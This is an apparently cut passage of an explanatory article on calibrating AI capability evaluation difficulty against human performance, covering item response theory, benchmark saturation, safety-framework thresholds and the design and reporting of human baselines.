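# How the difficulty of advanced AI capability evaluations is set against human competence

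## What a capability evaluation measures and what makes a task difficult

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system tasks and score the results, usually to compare systems, to follow progress or to judge whether a system could do something dangerous. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that different evaluators can run on different systems. Evaluators of earlier language models mostly asked questions and graded the replies. Newer evaluations also test agents, which are models that act in several steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or code.

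A score of 60% could be strong or weak depending on the tasks, so designers need to know how hard their tasks are. They usually judge this by which people can do a task, how often they succeed, and how long they take. This is complicated because a task can be hard in one sense and easy in another.

### The parts of an evaluation

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, has 500 tasks. Each task gives the agent a real problem report from an open-source Python project as its instructions. The agent works on the project's code with whatever tools it has and submits a change. A scorer (also known as a grader) then runs the project's tests, and the agent passes only if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. The agent's pass rate is the share of tasks it passes.

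Other evaluations have the same parts with different contents. The scorer might compare a short answer with a key, or it might be a second language model that grades an essay against written criteria. People can often take the same test as an AI system. METR, a research nonprofit, times software engineers on the tasks it sets for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR gives the engineers and the AI systems the same instructions, answer field and scorer.

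A language model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test, so an agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used public SWE-bench Verified results to estimate how much each contributes. Most models on the leaderboard had run in only one scaffold, which makes the two contributions nearly impossible to separate, so the more useful estimates come from 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, differences between models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, differences between scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings for 5%. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs, and the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Some individual effects were also large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet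 got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

Faulty scorers can matter even more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their answers could not be reproduced exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

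Finally, a model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually run each task several times and have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of passing a task on any one attempt. Over three independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of passing at least once (written as pass@3) but only a 42% chance of passing every time (pass^3). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and public bodies, says in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the choice between the two changes what the evaluation measures. Below, a pass rate always means the chance of success on a single attempt.

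### Three meanings of "difficult"

Calling a task difficult can mean that few people succeed at it, that people need a long time for it, or that few AI models succeed at it. A task can be difficult in one of these senses and easy in another.

Suppose a folder holds photographs of 300 shop receipts, and the task is to enter each date and total in a spreadsheet and report the sum spent in March. Of 100 office workers, 90 get the sum right, taking about five hours each. An AI agent gets it right in 1 attempt out of 20, because its scaffold shrinks the photographs and it misreads digits. The task is easy if difficulty is measured by the share of people who succeed, fairly hard if it is measured by the time they need, and very hard for the agent.

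If the scaffold delivered the photographs at full size and the agent then passed 19 times out of 20, the task would be easy for the agent, but it would take people just as long as before and be no harder for them. If the shopkeepers had instead written everything by hand in Georgian, with the amounts in words, almost none of the 100 office workers would pass, but those who read Georgian would still need about five hours. METR's measure of task length would barely change, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts.

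The Georgian receipts also show that difficulty depends on who takes the test. From here on, a task's difficulty means how likely a stated group of test-takers, human or AI, is to fail it. Time is a separate quantity that evaluators use as a stand-in for difficulty. The most prominent example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

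There is evidence that difficulty for people and difficulty for models differ in real benchmarks too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond was for 22 language models. GPQA-Diamond is a set of advanced science questions whose writers labelled them by level, from hard undergraduate to expert. The typical question at each level was about equally hard for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers may have misjudged what is hard for people. We can't determine which from these data, because the labels are the writers' opinions of human difficulty rather than measurements of it.

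### The item response curve

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of test-takers who fail, but that share depends on how skilled the group is. A task that half of beginners fail is easier than one that half of experts fail.

Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together, from the record of who passed what. It comes from educational testing, where the test-takers are students and the "items" are exam questions. AI researchers have borrowed it for years. An early adaptation, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), treated AI systems as the examinees and video games as the items. A common version gives the probability P that a test-taker passes a task as

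P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's slope, a positive number that psychologists call its discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and for a given slope, P depends only on the gap between them. When they are equal, exp(0) = 1 and P is one half, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing it. With a slope of 1, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below it passes 27% of the time.

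The slope controls how sharply success depends on ability. The Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) illustrates this with three test questions whose slopes are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6. For one student half a unit above a question's difficulty and another half a unit below it, the formula gives pass rates of 78% and 22% if the slope is 2.5, so a single answer is decent evidence about which student is which. If the slope is 0.6, the rates are 57% and 43%, and a single answer is much weaker evidence.

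To fit the curve, a statistician takes a table with one row per test-taker and one column per task, and looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain the passes and failures. Bulut's table had 166 agents and 500 tasks, or 83,000 results. The median slope was 2.3, so on a typical task the pass rate rose from 24% for an agent half a unit of ability below the task's difficulty to 76% for one half a unit above it.

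Exams for people may have thousands of candidates, but an AI benchmark tends to have many tasks and few models, so the estimates for individual tasks can be shaky. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a check on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests where a safe reply counts as a pass. The paper split its models into two halves and fitted the curve to each. The 25 requests with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of that slope in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Statistical methods that pull extreme estimates back towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

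Second, a single difficulty number assumes that tasks have the same, or nearly the same, order of difficulty for everyone. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models differ in which questions they do relatively well on. People and models may differ from each other much more. The formula works equally well for either group, but estimating difficulty for people requires results from people, because a difficulty fitted to models' results describes difficulty for models.

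### Why a task says most when the test-taker passes it half the time

The same curve shows which tasks are worth including in a test. An evaluator learns nothing from a task that a system is certain to pass or certain to fail. Fisher information, which can be calculated from the formula, measures how much the evaluator can learn from a task.

Imagine a small increase in ability. The pass rate rises at the rate given by the slope of the curve at that point, which calculus shows to be aP(1 − P). This is the signal. The noise is the randomness of a single pass-or-fail result, whose variance is P(1 − P). Information is the signal squared, divided by the noise:

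a²P²(1 − P)² / P(1 − P) = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) equals ¼ − (P − ½)², so it is largest when P is one half, where the information is 0.25a². A single result is noisiest there, but the signal is also strongest, and it outweighs the noise because it enters the formula squared. Doubling the slope quadruples the information at a given pass rate.

At a pass rate of 98%, the information is 0.98 × 0.02 × a², or about 0.02a². Information adds up across tasks if their results are independent for a given ability, so an evaluator needs about thirteen times as many tasks at 98% as at 50% to measure ability equally well. The standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, which gives the following numbers for tasks with a slope of 1.

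| Pass rate on each task | Information per task | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 157 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 527 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |

The table is symmetrical, so tasks that a system passes 2% of the time are as uninformative as those it passes 98% of the time. A pass rate moderately above or below 50% reduces the information only slightly, and the loss becomes severe only near 0% or 100%.

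So no task is informative for every test-taker. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, simulated a model improving during training and calculated how informative each question was in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Very easy questions were the most informative at the start of training, and very difficult ones at the end. Evaluators can therefore choose each new task to match their current estimate of a system's ability, as some computerised school exams do. When Bulut replayed finished SWE-bench Verified runs in this way, ability estimates from 25 tasks correlated at 0.98 with estimates from all 500.

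### Floor and ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when tasks are so easy that large differences in ability produce only small differences in score. A floor effect is the same problem with tasks so hard that nearly everyone fails. Both occur because the curve is flat at its ends. Suppose every task has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Two systems with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 will score about 38% and 62%. Two systems with abilities of 4 and 5 are also one unit apart, but they will score 98.2% and 99.3%, a gap that a few mislabelled answers could hide. If all the strong models are in this region, the benchmark is saturated.

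Scores can bunch up well before they reach 98%. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 87.6%, 91% and 91.5%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares these results with its own task of writing formal logical proofs, on which the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%. Some of the contrast is probably because writing proofs is a different skill, since Gemini went from marginally behind DeepSeek to 45 points ahead. But the MATH 500 scores alone gave no reason to expect such large differences on a related task.

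The floor is not always at zero. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version of the curve allows for this by adding a lower limit, c, below which the pass rate does not fall:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that c is often somewhat below the chance rate in practice. A score of 27% on such a test is still weak evidence of any ability, while 27% on SWE-bench Verified means the agent fixed 135 real software problems.

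When every agent fails a task, the results give only a lower bound on its difficulty. Bulut's data include 27 tasks, out of 500, that none of the 166 agents solved. These tasks might be just beyond the agents' abilities or far beyond them, and some might be impossible. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. For example, its tests might look for a file in a location that the instructions never mention. The engineers recommend writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes the scorer, to prove that success is possible. A person who passes the task under the same instructions and scorer also proves this.

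## Why difficulty is aimed at human level instead of basic language tasks

Before about 2020, the main benchmarks for language models were sets of short exercises that any fluent reader can do. Designers moved to harder material because models kept matching the human scores used as the reference.

In April 2018, a team led from New York University released GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks. In one, the test-taker judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, and in another, whether a film review is positive. Briefly trained crowd workers averaged 87.1 points out of 100. The best system at the time of release scored about 70, but by June 2019 a model called XLNet had reached 88.4, although it beat the crowd workers on only four of the nine tasks.

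By then, several of the same researchers had published SuperGLUE (May 2019), a set of eight tasks on which models still did clearly worse than people. The human baseline score was 89.8, and models from Microsoft and Google passed it around the start of 2021, about twenty months later.

MMLU (September 2020) compared models with experts instead of crowd workers. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law. GPT-3, the strongest model in the original tests, scored 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. No group of experts took the whole test. MMLU's creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the scores of top exam candidates where they could find them and educated guesses elsewhere. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Researchers who checked 5,700 of the questions by hand later estimated that 6.5% of MMLU contains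 errors, so even a perfect test-taker would probably score well below 100%.

BIG-bench (2022) collected more than 200 tasks from some 450 contributors, who wanted problems that existing models couldn't solve. Its organisers recorded both the average and the best score of their human raters. Google's PaLM model beat the average rater on a subset of 58 tasks in April 2022, two months before the BIG-bench paper appeared. Another group then selected 23 tasks on which models had not yet beaten the average rater. The average rater scored 67.7% on these and the best rater 94.4%. By October 2022 OpenAI's Codex model had reached 73.9%, so whether it had reached human level depends on which rater it is compared with.

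New benchmarks are still being created and solved "with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### The argument in four premises

The case for aiming at human level goes roughly like this:

1. A test is informative only if the systems that take it sometimes fail.
2. Strong models almost always pass basic language tasks.
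3. People make decisions about safety and work in terms of human skill.
4. Evaluators should be able to detect a capability before a system fully has it.

Designers should therefore choose tasks at the level of skilled people and somewhat beyond.

A test needs some failures because, on the item response curve, a task is nearly uninformative at pass rates close to 0% or 100%. Those failures can be rare, though. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a model to copy a million prescriptions into a database. A model that is right 99% of the time will make about 10,000 errors, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will make about 1,000. A test of 1,000 prescriptions would turn up about ten errors from the worse model and one from the better, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Easy tasks are still worth testing when rare failures would be serious, but evaluators need many such tasks.

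The history above is decent evidence that strong models pass basic language tasks. However, a model can exceed the human average while scoring below people on individual exercises, as XLNet did. Models also still fail some tasks that people find simple, so those tasks remain informative.

The first two premises set difficulty relative to models, so they require only tasks that current models sometimes fail. Multiplying two 30-digit numbers without a calculator might be such a task. If some models succeeded 40% of the time and others 70%, the test would separate them well. But few people would know what to do with the result, because hardly any decision depends on whether a system can multiply long numbers unaided. The argument requires human-level difficulty only once it adds the claim that decisions are about human skill.

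### Thresholds that refer to a kind of person

Employers ask whether a system can do the work of an accountant or a programmer. AI companies ask similar questions about danger, and they have put some of the answers in safety frameworks, their published policies for handling severe risks from their models. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company expects to need stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

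Many thresholds refer to people, but the people differ widely in expertise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, covers models that could stand in for "world-leading specialists", of whom there might be a few hundred. Another, for automated research, covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

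OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a similar range. It has thresholds for helping a novice create a known biological threat, for helping an expert develop a new one, and for having the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but the 2025 version is still the published one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, grades the risk of losing control of a model partly by comparing the model with experts. The model falls short of expert humans in the lowest tier, is broadly equivalent to them in the middle tier, and is "superior to the most expert humans" on most complex projects in the top tier.

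"Human level" could therefore mean a novice's level, an expert's, or a whole company's, and each of these requires a different evaluation.

To test whether a model crosses a threshold for helping novices, the designer has to compare novices who use the model with novices who don't. Suppose 100 biology graduates attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with ordinary tools, and 12 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with the model's help, and 35 succeed. The model's contribution, often called uplift, is 23 percentage points. Testing the model alone could overestimate uplift, because a model that can describe the whole procedure may be little help to someone who lacks the manual skill to carry it out. It could also underestimate uplift, because a model that can explain only part of the procedure may help a great deal if most novices get stuck there. The procedure should be one that novices usually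 fail without help, since the model can't improve much on a success rate of 95%.

The designer also has to decide what "without help" means. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those from 2023. The same model could look more helpful against a 2021 baseline than a 2023 one.

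Testing a threshold about replacing specialists requires tasks that specialists can do and other well-trained people can't. Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes, and asks whether the team would still need to recruit a specialist if it had the model. Tasks that a recent PhD can do are too easy to answer this, even if almost no one else could do them. If only a few hundred specialists exist, it is also hard to find enough of them to take the test.

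No individual has the skill of an entire research staff, so a designer can only sample the staff's work. A model that scores well on the samples may still be unable to do the whole job. If a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model has an independent 95% chance at each, it will finish without an error only 36% of the time. A model that could notice and repair its mistakes would do better, but testing for that ability requires projects long enough for the model to use it.

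No human can serve as a reference for abilities beyond those of the best people. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement can be met by "a superhuman research-scientist agent". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models already exceed people in narrow areas and that the company gives no criterion for distinguishing such an agent from these models. This seems right to me as a criticism of the wording, and an evaluation designer would have to supply the criterion before choosing tasks.

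### Thresholds that refer to an effect

Other thresholds concern what happens in the world once people use the model. The three companies' thresholds for automated AI research show the difference, because each company has one of each type.

| Company | Threshold as a human role | Threshold as an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research |
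| OpenAI | An agent is a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, either column is enough. Google DeepMind treats the two as separate levels and recommends stronger security for the human role.

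Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each ordinarily improve threefold a year, for a ninefold overall gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled pace is an 81-fold gain in one year. The company compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect and the fastest it has sustained, over at least three model generations, without much help from AI.

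Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still improves only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold gain (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, in which case tripling algorithmic progress takes about nine times as much labour. On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. A designer who timed researchers with and without AI and found that they worked twice as fast with it would still be far from showing that Anthropic had reached its threshold.

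To test for the effect directly, an evaluator needs a scale that covers models from several years, with tasks hard enough for the newest. The evaluator also has to work out how much of any acceleration comes from AI rather than from extra staff or computing power. Neither step requires a human baseline.

METR attempted this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most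 informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, whereas Anthropic had written in a filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The range of estimates is wide enough to allow either view.

Some thresholds describe tasks rather than a role or an effect. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, for example, includes finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. An evaluator can test this by giving an agent such systems to attack, whether or not any person could do the same.

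Only some decisions, therefore, are about human skill. When a threshold refers to a novice, an expert or a team, that is a reason to set task difficulty at human level. When it refers to an effect, comparisons with people can help explain the result, but task difficulty should depend on what the models can do.

### Detecting a capability early

Companies need time to prepare protections, so they want a warning before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones, meant to flag a model that might reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. If progress is fast enough to use up the margin between the two thresholds, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

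This is a reason to include tasks below the threshold as well as at it. Suppose tasks at the threshold have a difficulty of 4 on the item response scale and a slope of 1, and four successive models have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the models' pass rates on these tasks and on tasks with a difficulty of 2.

| Model's ability | Tasks at the threshold (difficulty 4) | Easier tasks (difficulty 2) |
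|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |

With 50 tasks of each type, the first model would pass about 1 threshold task and the second about 2, a difference that could easily be luck. On the easier tasks, they would pass about 6 and 13. The easier tasks show the rise sooner, provided they draw on the same ability and models improve gradually enough for the rise to be caught.

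Easier tasks can also rule a capability out. If an agent can't complete a necessary step of a cyberattack, it can't complete the attack. Success on that step proves much less, since the agent may fail at a later one. OpenAI likewise notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Failure is good evidence only if evaluators have tried hard to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

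As models improve, they pass the easier tasks, and evaluators can no longer use those tasks to rule out more advanced capabilities. OpenAI reached this point with its model Astra in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the highest cybersecurity threshold, so the company tightened security and paused some internal work. About three and a half weeks later, on September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, after further tests, that the model did meet the threshold.

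Evaluators can also disagree about whether models have crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Early detection is therefore a reason to use tasks with a range of difficulty, from those that current models sometimes pass up to the threshold itself. When models are strong and the threshold is defined by expert ability, much of that range is at skilled human level. Somewhat harder tasks make sense when the threshold is beyond the best individuals, or when models are so close to those individuals that the test would soon be too easy.

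Companies may keep using people as the reference even for superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) writes that the proposal amounts to having no limits, and notes that it refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity ordinarily means how well a model predicts the next word of a text, which is a very basic language task. Scores need not level off at human level, so perplexity could still distinguish between strong models after they have passed every exam. But a perplexity score alone doesn't show how a model compares with a chemist or an engineer. To set a limit relative to people, someone would still have to give people and models the same tasks and relate the results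 to perplexity.

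## Which humans to compare with, and how their performance is measured

To compare a model with people, an evaluator has to decide which people to test, under what conditions, and how to turn their results into one number. An evaluation's reference group is the people whose performance defines "human level", and its human baseline is that group's measured performance on the same tasks under stated conditions. Any of these decisions can change the baseline enough to determine whether a model scores above or below it.

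### Reference groups

The broadest comparison group in common use is the general adult population. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small computer games whose rules the player has to discover. Its human baseline comes from 486 members of the public. Educated non-specialists are a narrower group. According to *VISTA* (2026), the benchmark BabyVision used 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

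Other designers use experts. For *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose and interpret AI experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task. Only the best human result on each task was kept, so the reference is the best individual tested, not the typical expert. A reference group can also be made up of teams.

The right group of humans to compare with depends on the decision the evaluation informs. A random sample of 1,000 adults would be of little use for a safety threshold about specialists, since it might not contain a single virologist.

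Whether a model outperforms humans can depend on which human score it is compared with. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 mathematics competition in which the research institute gave 23 problems to eight teams at MIT. Each team had four or five strong undergraduates and subject experts, and 4.5 hours. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems (22%). The teams solved between three and six each, averaging 19%, and eight problems (35%) were solved by at least one team. The model therefore scored above the average team, below the best team, and well below all the teams combined.

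Epoch AI thinks the teams' average score is a little too low, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. It thinks the combined score is too high, because that score gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Models have since improved so much that the choice between the two scores no longer matters for this benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, a harder set of FrontierMath problems.

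One drawback of using the best individual as the baseline is that the baseline rises with the number of people tested. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two people will on average score 5.6 points above the group's mean, the best of three 8.5 points, and the best of ten about 15 points. Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts per task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert to reach the same score. That is impressive, but weaker evidence than beating the best of ten experts would be.

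An average human score also depends on how it is calculated. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, gave visual grid puzzles to 407 people, who solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted, including many that were left out of the final benchmark. On the final tasks, the researchers report an average of 66% if every attempt counts equally and 75% if every task does. They also report that people can solve 100% of the tasks, because at least two people solved each one. That result was partly guaranteed in advance, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. A model that scored 70% on the final tasks would be above the 66% average but below the other two figures.

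### How many people to test

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Its human baseline is 83.7%, the average of nine people. If the standard deviation of their scores was 10 points, the standard error of the average would be 10/√9, or 3.3 points. With nine people, a 95% interval would extend 2.31 standard errors either way, or about 8 points. The true average for people like these could then plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 91%.

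Models from several generations score within this range. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 76.4%, just inside it, on an earlier version of SimpleBench's leaderboard. The SimpleBench site later carried a claim that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the claim is now crossed out. The software company Tabbit reports a score of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, which is above the baseline but inside the range. On these assumptions, the nine people's scores aren't enough to show whether any of the three models is better or worse than the average person.

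Passing the human average would be a modest step. If the average were exactly 83.7% and scores were normally distributed, a model scoring 81.9% would beat about 43% of people, and one scoring 86.6% would beat about 61%.

Testing more people helps, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 100 people. Giving each person more questions also helps. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the nine people answered only some of the questions, whereas models answer all 213 five times. If each person had answered 25, for example, the scores of equally able people would have varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

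Small samples also make it hard to compare reference groups with each other. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills such as judging one's own confidence and working out what other people believe. Twelve engineers averaged 66.7, twelve PhD students 65.8 and twelve high-school students 62.7. A model that scored 64 would be above the high-school students and below the other two groups. But if the spread within each group was again 10 points, the confidence interval for the difference between two groups would be more than 8 points either way, so the order of the groups could be due to chance.

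One way to choose a sample size is to keep recruiting until the results stabilize. *PICon* (2026) recruited in five waves and stopped at 63 people, when adding a wave no longer changed the statistics significantly. This is limited evidence of stability, because each comparison was between the current pool and the previous one, and most of the people were in both. A stable average also doesn't show that the sample is representative. *PICon* used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know, and recruiting more people this way might have left the results just as unrepresentative.

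### Pay, preparation and people who give up

Effort affects scores, so designers often pay participants for success as well as attendance. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. Some responded by quickly abandoning hard games and looking for easy ones, and the organisers excluded their sessions. Other studies hide attention checks among the questions. *GAIN* (2026), which asked workers to make decisions in workplace scenarios, included dummy scenarios that told them which option to choose.

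Exclusions like these remove people who aren't trying, but they can also remove people who find the task too hard. Suppose 100 people attempt a task. Sixty succeed, 20 fail after a serious attempt, and 20 quit in the first minute. The pass rate is 60% if the quitters count and 75% if they don't. ARC-AGI-3 counts a session as an attempt only if it has more than 30 actions, which excludes the earliest quitters. Among the attempts that count, the median failure lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. Many of those who failed must have given up, and a larger bonus might have persuaded some to continue.

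ARC-AGI-3 also excludes failures from its human baseline. For each level of a game, the organisers take the median number of actions used by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. If four out of ten people complete a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the baseline is 40, and the six who failed have no effect on it. A model that finishes in 40 actions therefore matches a typical successful player but outperforms most of the people who tried. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels.

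How much the human participants prepare depends on what the designer wants to measure. ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to learn something new, so each person got one attempt at each game and no instructions. TasteVal measures expert judgement, so Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting. Without this preparation, the experts would have spent part of the test remembering what other people had already tried.

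### Time, tools and matching tasks

A time limit can make a test measure speed rather than ability. Teams in the FrontierMath competition had about 12 minutes per problem if they worked on each one together, or about 50 minutes per problem if they divided the problems among members. In a survey afterwards, participants said they had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time. METR records how long successful engineers take instead of using a fixed time.

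*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how testing conditions affect people's accuracy on questions about images. The study took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and tested people under four conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before the image or only afterwards. Accuracy ranged from 67% for people who saw the image briefly and then the question, to 81% for people who read the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than the 67% group, but only 6 scored higher than the 81% group.

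Nobody would define human level by an 80-millisecond glimpse, so the 14-point gap exaggerates the problem. But a designer might easily show the question only after the image, which lowered people's scores by 5 points even when they had unlimited time to look. How the image is displayed also matters. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 99%, while Kang and colleagues' participants reached 61% at best. Being unable to zoom in may explain part of that difference, but the comparison is rough because the researchers also used a sample of the questions and a different format.

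People and models should also answer the same questions in the same format. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options to some questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. *GAIN* gave workers the same instructions as the models but let them click a button where models had to produce structured text, which seems harmless because formatting was not the skill being tested. People rarely have time for a whole benchmark, so designers often give them a sample. Li and colleagues selected 153 of their 14,381 questions, keeping the same mix of difficulty, and tested the models on the same 153. The best model scored 66.8 on the sample and 66.1 on the full set, which suggests that the two were about equally hard.

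### How baselines are reported

A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found that poor human baselines are common. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the problems it found include small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. SimpleBench's baseline has at least the first two of these problems.

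Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without such details, nobody can repeat the tests or tell which of two conflicting scores to believe, though the omissions don't show that the tests were badly run.

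Better reporting would take little effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they had. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, and justify summarising human and AI results in different ways, such as comparing a model's average with the best person's score. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

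### A scale based on the world population

Good reporting still leaves each benchmark with its own reference group, so a model that is "above human level" on two benchmarks may have beaten students on one and professors on the other. Romero and colleagues propose to put all tasks on scales with a single reference group, the population of the world. A task's level is

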